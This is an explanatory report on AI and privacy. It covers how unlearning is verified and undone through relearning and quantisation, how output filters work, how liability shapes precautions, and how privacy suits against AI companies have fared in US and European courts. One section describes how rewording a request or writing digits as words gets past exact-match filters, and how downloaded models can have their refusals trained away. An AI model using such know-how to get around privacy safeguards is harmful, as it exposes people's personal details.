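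The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides ways to verify unlearning into tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its parameters. Behavioural tests are easier to run from outside but also easier to fool. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu faked unlearning in image classifiers by changing only the outputs, which fooled behavioural tests about 97% of the time. Their own test caught over 99% of the fakes, but it needs access to the model's internal activity. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise criticises audits of language models for checking outputs and missing what remains inside the model.

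### Removed knowledge can come back

Unlearning may not last even when a developer does it in good faith. In one test, researchers retrain the altered model on half of the facts it was meant to forget, then question it about the other half. If the facts were gone, this retraining should do little to help the model answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% with leading unlearning methods. Further training on harmless, unrelated material can also undo unlearning, so a customer who adapts a model might unknowingly restore someone's details.

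Compression can have the same effect. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs faster and more cheaply, a process called quantisation. Four-bit quantisation allows each parameter only 16 values. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.43 to 0.41, and the nearest permitted value to both is 0.4, rounding erases the change. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that standard methods often make changes too small to survive rounding, so the model returns to its earlier behaviour. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that compression weakens the forgetting more than it weakens the model's general ability.

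Both teams propose remedies, and newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested one of these on news articles and books. After four-bit compression, the model's score for reproducing the forgotten text stayed below 1 for the books but rose from 1.1 to 5.8 for the news. A developer that tests only the full-size model could therefore certify a deletion, then partly reverse it by releasing the compressed version.

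Unlearning can also affect other people. Saha and Sinha cite research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that removing some records can make others that were previously safe easier to detect.

### Does a later fix cure unlawful training?

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that a developer would remain liable even if unlearning worked perfectly, so that the altered model's outputs were statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the data. In their view, the wrong was complete when the developer copied the material, just as a thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still stolen them. The developer also keeps what it gained by not paying for the material and reaching the market sooner.

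Their argument is mainly about copyright, and it assumes that training without permission infringes. They answer the fair-use objection by arguing that a chatbot competes with the works it was trained on, but American courts have not settled whether such training is fair use. The argument applies to privacy only where the law forbids collecting or using the data. If a company had no lawful basis under the GDPR for training on Fernando's number, unlearning it later would not make that training lawful. If the wrong is disclosure, as in the American privacy torts, a fix that works before anyone sees the number prevents the wrong.

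If a later fix cancels liability, a developer can train on anything and clean up when someone complains. But a developer that has already trained its model has no legal reason to repair it if the fix does not reduce liability at all. Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that later measures may limit the damages a company owes, which would preserve some incentive to repair.

They recommend that developers save frequent copies of the model during training. If a source is disputed, the developer would return to the last copy made before it went in and train forward without it, instead of using unlearning. They also want developers to keep verifiable records of where their data came from, with cryptographic proofs that would let an auditor confirm that a source was absent without seeing the rest of the data. Going back requires little retraining if the source entered near the end of training, and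 nearly as much as starting again if it entered at the beginning. Putting sensitive data early, as Wei and colleagues suggest, reduces memorisation but increases the retraining needed to remove that data.

### What happens when someone asks for deletion

Companies can delete stored records much more easily than they can change a model. Under California law, a business normally has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can extend this to 90. Nobody retrains a large model for each request in that time, though a developer could collect many requests and leave the data they cover out of its next model.

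The policies that King and colleagues studied deal mostly with users' chats. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but for three years, separated from the user's account, if human reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. A model trained on a chat may still carry its influence after the chat is deleted.

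Fernando has no chat to delete, but a developer could remove his number from its stored data, so that the next model does not learn it, and block the number in answers until then. Bogen and colleagues compare blocking with a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which required Google to remove certain links from the European versions of its search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. To block a number, the company may have to keep it on a list, even though the person asked the company to forget it.

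### Output filters and downloadable models

An output filter may check each answer for exact matches with a list, look for patterns such as nine digits in a row, or use a second model to judge whether the answer exposes someone. A developer can add a filter in days at little cost, and it can block a home address however the chatbot got it, even from a data broker's live page.

Filters that match exact text are easy to get around. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which a filter blocked every word-for-word copy of training text, but users could still get the memorised information by asking for it in a slightly different style. A filter that blocks a phone number might miss the same digits written out as words. Inferences are harder to filter, because a sentence like "she probably teaches in Edinburgh" matches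 no list and contains nothing that looks private. Stricter filters block more of these answers but also more harmless ones.

The filter is part of the product rather than the model, so once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run a copy without it. The developer can't recall or update those copies, and further training can remove refusals and reverse unlearning. Only precautions that kept the information out of the model in the first place reliably work after a download. A company that builds a product on a downloaded model can add its own filter, but a stalker running the model at home won't add one.

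### Where the visible fix beats the effective one

The table ranks the precautions for a memorised detail, such as Fernando's number if it came from an old listing, and for a suit over its disclosure, with 1 as the best. The rankings are rough judgements, and neighbouring precautions could easily swap places.

| Precaution | Rank for reducing harm | Rank for reducing the chance of losing a suit | Could an outsider check it? |
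|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | 1 | 5 | Only with the training code and records |
| Leaving out risky sources | 2 | 6 | Only with the training data |
| Removing personal data | 3 | 4 | Only with the training data |
| Removing duplicates | 4 | 7 | Only with the training data |
| Refusal training | 5 | 2 | Yes, by asking the chatbot |
| Output filter | 6 | 1 | Yes, by asking the chatbot |
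| Unlearning | 7 | 3 | Partly; outputs can mislead |

Of the measures available to a developer, the three that can be added after pre-training (filters, refusals and unlearning) reduce harm the least but protect best against liability. A claimant's lawyer will probably start by typing the client's name into the chatbot. If a filter blocks the answer, there may be no case, even though a former partner who words the request differently, or downloads the model, can still get the client's number. Filters and refusals are also easy to show a judge as evidence of reasonable care. Unlearning lets the developer offer a certificate that a particular person's data has been removed, which is persuasive even if the data is still in the model.

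Differential privacy could be a strong defence at trial, because an expert could show that a single page had almost no chance of affecting the model. But the developer would have to accept a much weaker model for a small reduction in expected liability, since victims rarely discover a leak and few cases get as far as expert evidence.

The rankings are more similar for other kinds of harm. When a chatbot finds an address on a live page or works out who wrote a forum post, cleaning the training data does little, while refusals and filters prevent the most harm and are also the easiest to see. Liability would then reward roughly the right precautions. Unlearning would still get more credit than it deserves, since it removes neither the web page nor the model's ability to reason from clues.

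A suit over the collection of data rather than its disclosure would change which defences work best for memorised details too. Leaving out risky sources would become the best defence, and a filter would offer almost none. The claimant would then need to see the training data.

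## How have privacy suits against AI companies fared in American courts?

The first privacy suits against AI companies challenged the collection of training data, and they failed before any plaintiff saw that data. Later suits have mostly concerned what companies do with users' chats, and a few concern what a model outputs. The table lists fourteen suits filed between June 2023 and October 2026. None has produced a judgment for the plaintiffs. "Pending" means the court had made no final ruling at the last reported step.

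| Target | Filed | Case | Claim | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | June 2023 | P.M. v. OpenAI | Scraping personal information to train ChatGPT and DALL-E | Plaintiffs dropped it, September 2023 |
| Training data | July 2023 | J.L. v. Alphabet | Scraping personal information to train Google's models | Continued as a copyright case |
| Training data | September 2023 | Cousart v. OpenAI | Using stolen personal data for training | Judge dismissed it, May 2024, with leave to amend |
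| Users' data | January 2025 | De La Torre v. LinkedIn | Sharing private messages to train AI | Plaintiff dropped it after nine days |
| Users' data | 2025 | Taylor v. ConverseNow | AI assistant listened in on a phone order | Judge let it go ahead, August 2025 |
| Users' data | 2025 | Thele v. Google | Turning Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Judge dismissed it, July 2026, with 21 days to refile |
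| Users' data | May 2026 | Lim v. OpenAI | Sending ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google | Plaintiff dropped it after eight days |
| Users' data | May 2026 | Couture v. OpenAI | Sending ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google | Pending; OpenAI moved to dismiss, August 2026 |
| Users' data | May 2026 | Skaggs v. X.AI | Sending Grok chats to Google, Meta and TikTok | Pending; judge refused to move it to Texas, August 2026 |
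| Users' data | September 2026 | Two ChatGPT users v. OpenAI | Letting outside reviewers read chats | Pending |
| Users' data | October 2026 | Doe v. OpenAI | Acquiring children's data | Pending |
| Outputs | January 2026 | St. Clair v. xAI | Sexualised images made by Grok | Pending; xAI has sued her in Texas |
| Outputs | January 2026 | Doe v. xAI | Sexualised images made by Grok | Pending; xAI wants to move it to Texas |
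| Outputs | March 2026 | Jane Doe 1 v. United States | Exposing abuse survivors' details, partly through AI answers | Pending; new complaint, November 2026 |

The table covers only publicly known suits, so it would omit a victim who accepted a private payment or went to arbitration.

### Suits that ended before the evidence

Sixteen anonymous plaintiffs in P.M. v. OpenAI accused OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of scraping private information from hundreds of millions of people, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023). Their complaint included wiretapping and anti-hacking claims. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* (2025) describes another claim, under Illinois's biometric law, that OpenAI had used the geometry of people's faces to train its image generator. The plaintiffs dropped the case within three months but kept the right to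 refile it.

Cousart v. OpenAI made similar allegations at greater length. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the 204-page complaint in a two-page ruling (Brittain, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*). He said its length and irrelevant passages made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate, and reminded the plaintiffs that they were in a court of law, "not a town hall meeting". He did not decide whether scraping invades anyone's privacy. The plaintiffs' lawyer promised a shorter version, but the suit seems to have gone no further, and one of the defence lawyers now lists it among her victories. The companion case against Google lost its privacy claims and continued as a copyright suit, which gave the claimants a clearer right to rely on.

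Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn after it disclosed in a privacy policy update that it used members' data for AI training. He dropped the suit nine days after filing it. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that, according to De La Torre's lawyer, LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it did not use private messages for training. The suit produced an answer that no LinkedIn member could have obtained alone, and did so faster than most regulators could. But LinkedIn volunteered the evidence because it helped its case, and a company with worse facts would have waited for discovery.

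### Standing

A claimant needs standing to reach discovery in a federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a credit bureau whose files wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent the flagged reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, and only those people could claim damages for the flag. The Court compared the other files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. A phone number that a model has memorised but never output seems similar, so its owner may also lack standing to claim damages.

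The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied *TransUnion* to online tracking in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft's software had recorded a woman's clicks and mouse movements on a pet supply website. The judges found no injury because she had not pointed to anything embarrassing or private that the software captured. They compared the tracking to a shop assistant watching customers move around a store.

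Trial judges have since looked closely at what information was shared. In October 2026, one dismissed a suit over Meta's tracking code on the California Department of Motor Vehicles website because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. That June, another let a claim against an online pharmacy proceed because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the same kind of code sent Meta information about his health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026).

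Thele v. Google applied this reasoning to a language model. Google had once asked users to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and two users said that it later switched the feature on by default. They argued that Gemini could have collected financial, medical and employment details from their messages. Judge Noel Wise ruled in July 2026 that Gemini's ability to do this was not an injury. Her most important reason, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), was that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Gemini tracking had affected their own data. They also had not noticed any sign that their data had been used, such as targeted advertisements. They could not get an injunction because they could turn the feature off. Vivian Wen and two other defence lawyers, writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, expect the ruling to matter as AI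 privacy suits multiply.

The ruling is hard on claimants because they must say what happened to their data before a judge will let them seek the company's records of what its model processed. But it is also defensible. If the possibility that a model had processed someone's data were enough, millions of Gmail users could sue over every new feature.

A tool's capabilities count for more when the company has clearly received the data. In Taylor v. ConverseNow, a customer phoned a restaurant and ConverseNow's AI assistant took the order. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* notes that Judge Susan Illston let claims under California's wiretap law go ahead in August 2025. In her analysis, ConverseNow's ability to use the calls for its own purposes helped make it an eavesdropper rather than a recording device for the restaurant. The customer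 knew which call the assistant had heard and what he had said in it, while the Gmail users had no comparable event to describe.

People harmed by a model's output have the least trouble establishing standing. A chatbot that gives a stranger someone's phone number has disclosed it to a third party, and Fernando, the Spanish engineer, could list the calls he received as a result.

### Consent, arbitration and the small print

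Consent usually defeats a privacy claim. Amargo Couture alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website passed her queries about her health and finances to Meta and Google. OpenAI answers that she consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Couture amended her complaint before the judge ruled on OpenAI's first motion to dismiss. The new version quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). Presumably she means that people who ask ChatGPT about their health do not expect advertisers to learn what they asked. OpenAI replies that its policies make no exception for health questions.

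Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that the judge in a suit over Facebook users' voiceprints has said Meta's terms would be "controlling". If Couture's judge takes the same view, broad wording in a policy that few people read could end the case.

A company's terms bind only users who had fair notice of them. Austin Skaggs alleges that Grok gives every conversation its own web address and that tracking code passes the address to Google, Meta and TikTok, so these companies could read the whole conversation. xAI tried to move his case to Texas under a clause in its terms. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused in August 2026 because Skaggs "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. Both sides had accepted that the case should move if the terms were valid,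 according to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* on Eric Goldman's blog. The ruling depended on the design of the sign-up and chat screens, so xAI can avoid the same result with future users by making the notice easier to see.

An arbitration clause works in the same way and usually hurts a case more, because it commonly rules out class actions too. The National Law Review describes a suit by parents who accused the game company Roblox of secretly recording their children's activity. The judge sent the case to arbitration because the sign-up screen gave clear notice that pressing "Sign Up" or "Continue" meant accepting the terms. Arbitration is also private, so it does little to warn other companies.

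Four people are suing xAI, alleging that Grok produced sexualised images of them. xAI says that the three who use X clicked "Got it" on an update notice and kept using their accounts, and that three other judges in the district have enforced the Texas clause in X's terms. The fourth is not alleged to use X, as KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* notes, so the clause is a much weaker defence against her.

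### Suing under one's own name

American courts expect claimants to use their real names, which is a particular burden for people suing over exposed personal information. Someone whose address leaked would have to put their name in a public court file, beside an account of what leaked. Chatbots can retrieve such documents, as ChatGPT seems to have done with Matt Novak's records request.

Judges sometimes let people sue under pseudonyms when the danger to them is serious. In the Ninth Circuit, they weigh the severity of the threatened harm, the reasonableness of the claimant's fear and the claimant's vulnerability to retaliation against fairness to the defendant and the public's interest in open courts. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge allowed the women suing over Grok's images to keep their pseudonyms, finding their fears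 of harm and retaliation reasonable. Someone who merely gets calls meant for a car wash would probably have to sue by name, and might reasonably decide not to sue.

### The Epstein survivors' suit

The case closest to the harms that journalists found in chatbots began on 26 March 2026. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the US Department of Justice published more than three million pages from its investigations of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A new law required the release but let the department withhold victims' personal details. The department nevertheless published thousands of pages without proper redaction, which affected about 100 survivors. The pages included some survivors' names, phone numbers, email addresses, home cities, occupations and photographs. In February, the department told a judge that it had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents.

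Erickson Kramer Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), filed on behalf of a survivor known as Jane Doe 1, alleges that Google kept the information in circulation. AI Mode, a version of Google's search, splits a question into parts, runs many searches and writes a single answer. According to the complaint, it repeatedly answered yes when asked whether her name appeared in the files, gave her full email address and added a link for writing to her. She and her lawyers notified Google several times in February and March, listing the addresses of specific pages, but the answers continued for weeks after her first request. The lawyers say that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar repeated tests.

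Google has not yet had to answer these allegations with evidence. If they are true, the comparison with the other chatbots would help to show that a precaution was available. Notice also matters, because Google could not plausibly say that it knew nothing of the risk, as most companies could if their chatbot gave out a stranger's number.

The survivors sue the United States under the Privacy Act, which sets minimum damages of $1,000 a person, or $100,000 for 100 people. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Doe v. Chao*, they must first prove actual damages. They also sue Google for public disclosure of private facts, negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and breach of California's unfair competition law, none of which carries a fixed sum. They ask for damages and an order to remove the details.

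Google's best-known defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It ordinarily defeats claims over search results, but it does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

The survivors therefore call AI Mode's answers "unique, Google-created content". Google can reply that the harmful part, her name and email address, came from the government's documents, and that summarising someone else's page does not make the information Google's own. Ninth Circuit judges ask whether the company contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. Under that test, the wording of the answer matters less than the connection it drew, so a judge might find that Google contributed when AI Mode matched a named woman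 to scattered documents and added a link for contacting her. The two legislators who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover text that AI generates, though their view does not bind judges.

Whatever the court decides about retrieved text, the defence should be weaker when a model exposes people in other ways. The model itself inferred that Fernleaf, the pseudonymous gardener, teaches in Edinburgh, and an invented phone number also comes from the model rather than a third party. Memorised text is an intermediate case, because a third party wrote it but the developer's training made the model reproduce it.

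Even without Section 230, Google could raise a First Amendment defence. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name after a sheriff's department mistakenly left it in a report in the press room. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper did not owe her damages, because it had lawfully obtained truthful information. The survivors could answer that the public has no interest in their email addresses, and that Google kept disclosing them after the government had withdrawn the files.

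No judge has ruled on any of this. The survivors added xAI as a defendant in June, and both companies moved to dismiss in August. On 28 September Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi paused discovery against the two companies because she could decide their motion from the complaint alone. She did not pause it against the government, because only the government held some of the facts. On 13 November the survivors filed a second amended complaint, and she denied the companies' motion as moot, leaving them free to file another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*.

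Jane Doe 1's lawyers had planned to add a claim under California's law against doxxing if discovery showed that Google meant to cause fear or harassment, but the pause prevents them from seeking that evidence for now. Under the current timetable, the judge will not consider whether the case can proceed as a class action until 28 September 2027, eighteen months after it began.

If a court refused Google and xAI Section 230 protection, the survivors would gain some leverage. In August, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal such a refusal. Google and xAI would face the same rule and would probably have to go through discovery before they could appeal, which might persuade them to settle.

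### Privacy suits that won

Two California juries found against technology companies in 2025, in suits that did not involve language models. In August, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's wiretap law by collecting data from users of Flo, a period and pregnancy tracking app. In September, another jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million to roughly 98 million people for continuing to collect data from their apps after they switched off a setting called Web & App Activity. The award came to a little over $4 each, or about $425 million of the more than $31 billion the claimants had asked for.

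The plaintiffs in both cases had evidence that chatbot victims rarely have. Flo's makers had built Meta's software into the app, and it sent Meta a labelled message when a user did something such as entering her week of pregnancy. An engineer could install the app, record and read these messages, and get the same result again. A language model's answer may change from one attempt to the next, and it has no label showing where a fact came from.

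Google had also offered every user the same switch, and its code ran in much the same way for everyone, so the same evidence applied to millions of people. The jury could compare what the switch appeared to do with what the code did. A model that has memorised personal data, however, may reproduce one person's address easily and another's almost never, so each class member might need separate evidence.

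California's wiretap law allows $5,000 for each violation, which gives lawyers a reason to pay for expert testimony. It could also lead to excessive damages, because a million claimants with one violation each could ask for $5 billion, whatever their actual losses.

Plaintiffs may not succeed even when the flow of their data can be traced. In March 2026 a judge refused to certify a class of people whose tax-filing websites had allegedly sent their information to Meta, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), which represented Meta. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that people who accused Google of secretly collecting data through its Chrome browser have had to continue their claims individually after failing to win class status.

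Couture and Skaggs have borrowed the approach of the Flo case, since they too allege that code on a web page sent readable information to a named company. But the claim would be the same against an ordinary online shop. A company worried about such a suit would remove the tracking code and leave its training data, deletion process and output filter unchanged. The suit of September 2026 over outside reviewers, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, is slightly more relevant to training, since developers use people's judgements of chats to improve models, but the users' complaint is that OpenAI misled them about privacy. The children's data suit that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* could reach further, because it challenges how OpenAI acquired the data. It is only weeks old, and eight state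 attorneys general filed their own suits the day after.

### Has anyone sued over memorised personal data?

None of the fourteen suits depends on a model having given out personal data that it memorised. The scraping suits challenged the collection of data and identified no leak. The Epstein survivors complain of retrieval, since AI Mode's answer cited the released documents and a searchable database of them. The Grok image suits concern pictures that Grok altered, and only one of them addresses training. In that suit, Doe v. xAI, the plaintiffs allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual content out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

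The closest ruling on memorisation came in a suit over news articles. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a case brought by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of misusing their articles in training. According to Nover's *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court*, she found that they had not shown harm and thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any particular article of theirs. The same objection would apply more strongly to a private person whose number appears on one old web page.

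The shortage of suits probably has more to do with how hard it is to notice a leak and pay a lawyer than with how often leaks occur. Leaks of memorised data may be rare, since models in the Enron experiments seldom recovered a detail that had appeared only once. But journalists found chatbots giving out real addresses and phone numbers by other routes within a few hours of trying. Those leaks have led to one suit, brought by people who had unusually grave injuries and could point to a government release.

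### What the defendants changed

Safeguards that AI companies adopted because of these suits are difficult to find. xAI restricted Grok's image feature on 8 January 2026, during a public outcry and a week before Ashley St. Clair sued. LinkedIn added its setting for opting out of training before De La Torre sued. In the Epstein case, survivors said some of their details were still fully viewable in July, four months after the first complaint.

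AI companies' clearest response to litigation has been legal. The people suing over Grok's images say that xAI revised its terms while their case was under way. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), after St. Clair sued in New York, xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that her suit breached its terms, and her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying". Deterrence theory predicts this response, since revising terms and suing a plaintiff cost far less than new training data.

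Older privacy suits have changed how companies behave. In 2024 Google settled a class action over Chrome's Incognito mode by agreeing to delete or anonymise billions of browsing records, rewrite its disclosures and block third-party cookies in that mode by default for five years. The class received no money. The Flo case is weaker evidence that suits change behaviour, because Flo stopped sending the data in 2019, when the Wall Street Journal exposed the practice and before the class action began. Google could comply with its settlement by finding the records in its logs and erasing or anonymising them. A court that ordered a developer to remove data from a trained model would have to accept either very expensive retraining or an unlearning method that may leave the data in place.

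## Can people in Europe win compensation for AI training on their data?

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation, and most awards under it so far concern leaked phone numbers and online tracking. Lawsuits over AI training are newer, and the main ones have not yet led to compensation.

### What a claimant must prove

A claimant has to prove that the company breached the GDPR, that they suffered damage, and that the breach caused it. The company must then pay unless it can show that it was not responsible.

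The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how little damage is enough for compensation in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). An Austrian man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked thirteen days later what data the company held on him. When it refused to answer, he demanded €1,000. The optician said he did this to one company after another.

The judges held that national courts can't require damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Losing control over one's data counts as damage even if nobody misuses it, and so does uncertainty about whether a company has processed it. But claimants must prove that they actually suffered this damage, and a fear of misuse must be well founded. Someone who hands over data just to create a claim gets no compensation if that decision was the main cause of the damage.

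The judges also held that a company can owe compensation for wrongly refusing to tell someone what data it holds. This could help people who suspect that a model was trained on their data. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, could ask Google whether his number was in its training data. If Google wrongly refused to answer, he might have a claim even if he couldn't prove memorisation, but he would still have to show that the uncertainty harmed him.

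American federal courts are stricter, as *TransUnion* showed. England kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU, and its Court of Appeal was more generous to claimants in August 2025. A pension administrator had posted the annual statements of more than 400 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. According to Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025*, the court held that the officers could allege a breach without showing that anyone had opened the letters, and that they did not have to meet a threshold of seriousness. The UK Supreme Court has agreed to hear an appeal. If the ruling stands, someone whose number a model has memorised but never output might be able to sue in England.

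A harder question for claims about AI training is whether people can lose control of data that was already public. A German appeal court said in March 2026 that they can't, according to Freshfields (2026). A developer that scraped public posts would rely on that ruling, but *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) treats the question as open. The paper also describes a November 2025 ruling by the German Federal Court of Justice on a music streaming service whose contractor had failed to delete its copies of customer data. Someone stole part of the data and offered it for sale. The court held that an earlier hack of the same data could reduce the award but did not rule out damage. A claimant whose details had leaked before a developer scraped them would rely on this ruling.

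### What courts have awarded

The leading German case concerns a Facebook feature that let users find people by phone number. In 2018 and 2019, strangers entered random numbers, matched them to profiles and collected the profile data. In April 2021, the data of about 533 million users appeared online. One of these users had made his number visible only to himself but left the separate search setting on its default, which let anyone use the number to find him. A regional court awarded him €250, but an appeal court then rejected his whole claim.

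In *VI ZR 10/24* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to the lower court, holding that losing control of personal data is itself damage and that the claimant did not have to list everyone to whom he had given his phone number. The court saw no legal objection to awarding about €100 for the loss of control alone, and strongly doubted that less than €10 would be enough. It said courts should consider how sensitive the data are, who could see them, for how long, and whether the person can regain control. The cost of changing a phone number could serve as a guide, and proven distress would justify a higher award.

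Lower courts have adopted this figure. In October 2026 a Munich appeal court ordered Meta to pay two users €100 each over the same leak, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gigantisches Datenleck*.

Awards are much higher when a company has followed someone across the web. Digital Policy Alert's *Higher Regional Court of Jena ordered Meta Group to pay EUR 3'000* reports a March 2026 ruling on the tools Meta supplies to other websites and apps. In 2025, a Leipzig court awarded €5,000 over the same tools. The Oberlandesgericht Naumburg's *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta* (2026) explains that until November 2023 Meta could follow every click, search and purchase on thousands of sites, even when people were not logged in to Facebook.

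At the top end, the EU's General Court awarded €50,000 to a person after the EU's anti-fraud office unlawfully disclosed information about them. According to JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, that person had lost a professorship offer and had medical evidence of harm, and the claim fell under a different regulation. Someone whose stalker found them through a chatbot might argue for a sum closer to this than to €100.

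The Court of Justice holds that damages under Article 82 of the GDPR serve only to compensate, not to deter. A judge therefore can't award more than the harm suffered, even if the breach was serious, repeated or deliberate, and can't apply the multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell recommend for companies that often escape liability. The GDPR leaves punishment to regulators' fines.

### Small sums and large groups

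Few people would go to court on their own for €100, although some German law firms have filed such claims in bulk. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires member states to let a body sue on behalf of a group for an injunction to stop an unlawful practice, or for redress such as compensation.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calculated that if all 6 million Germans affected by the Facebook leak claimed €100, Meta would owe €600 million. Far fewer people may actually claim. In December 2024, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Meta on behalf of the victims (vzbv, *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak*, 2024). The suit asks the court to settle the questions their claims have in common, and people must register to benefit. Registration was free, but only a little over 14,000 people had joined by 1 October 2025, with at least a month left to register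 (Particle.news, *Facebook Data Leak Case Opens in Hamburg*).

The next table multiplies €100 by the number of people in each of four groups. The totals are not forecasts, because no court has awarded €100 per person for AI training.

| Group | People | Total at €100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Germans affected by the Facebook leak | 6 million | €600 million |
| Those who had joined the suit by 1 October 2025 | 14,000 | €1.4 million |
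| Meta's monthly users in Europe | 400 million | €40 billion |
| The same share of those users as had joined the German suit (0.23%) | About 930,000 | €93 million |

Whether people have to sign up therefore matters far more than whether the award is €100 or €200. Claimants have also asked for much larger sums. heise online's *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model* describes a collective suit in Hamburg over Meta's tracking tools that seeks €5,000 for each adult and €10,000 for anyone affected as a minor. A litigation funder pays the costs and takes 9.5% of any compensation.

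### Berlin and Amsterdam disagree

On 30 April 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a suit against X by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), a Dutch foundation. SOMI sought at least €750 per user in Germany over tracking and a software fault that allegedly let outsiders link accounts to phone numbers or email addresses. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains the court's reasoning.

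German law allows a collective claim for compensation only if the individual claims are essentially of the same kind. After a successful claim, an administrator checks documents and pays out the money, but can't assess anyone's distress. The Berlin judges thought damage from a privacy breach depends on too many personal facts for a collective claim, including how long the loss of control lasted, whether anyone misused the data, how sensitive the data were and whether the user had already made them public. They refused to assume an average user, or to give everyone a minimum sum and leave people to sue individually for the rest.

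The Federal Court of Justice will hear the appeal on 25 February 2027, according to *BGH prüft Abhilfeklage gegen X wegen Datenschutzverstößen* (Schebitz, 2026).

German collective suits can succeed when documents show what each person lost. In November the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2026) upheld in principle a claim for refunds from a streaming service that had raised its prices without subscribers' consent. Each refund is the difference between the old and new price, plus interest. The BayObLG (2026), Bavaria's highest regional court, said in July that claims normally cannot be bundled if they require individual proof, unless the law requires the defendant to disprove the point at issue.

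The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view of privacy harm in October 2025, in a suit by three organisations against TikTok. A lower court had let their claims for financial loss proceed but found the claims for anxiety, anger and stress too individual. According to Clifford Chance, the appeal judges let the latter proceed too, because both kinds of claim arose from the same alleged breaches. The court could sort users who had suffered differently into categories when setting compensation.

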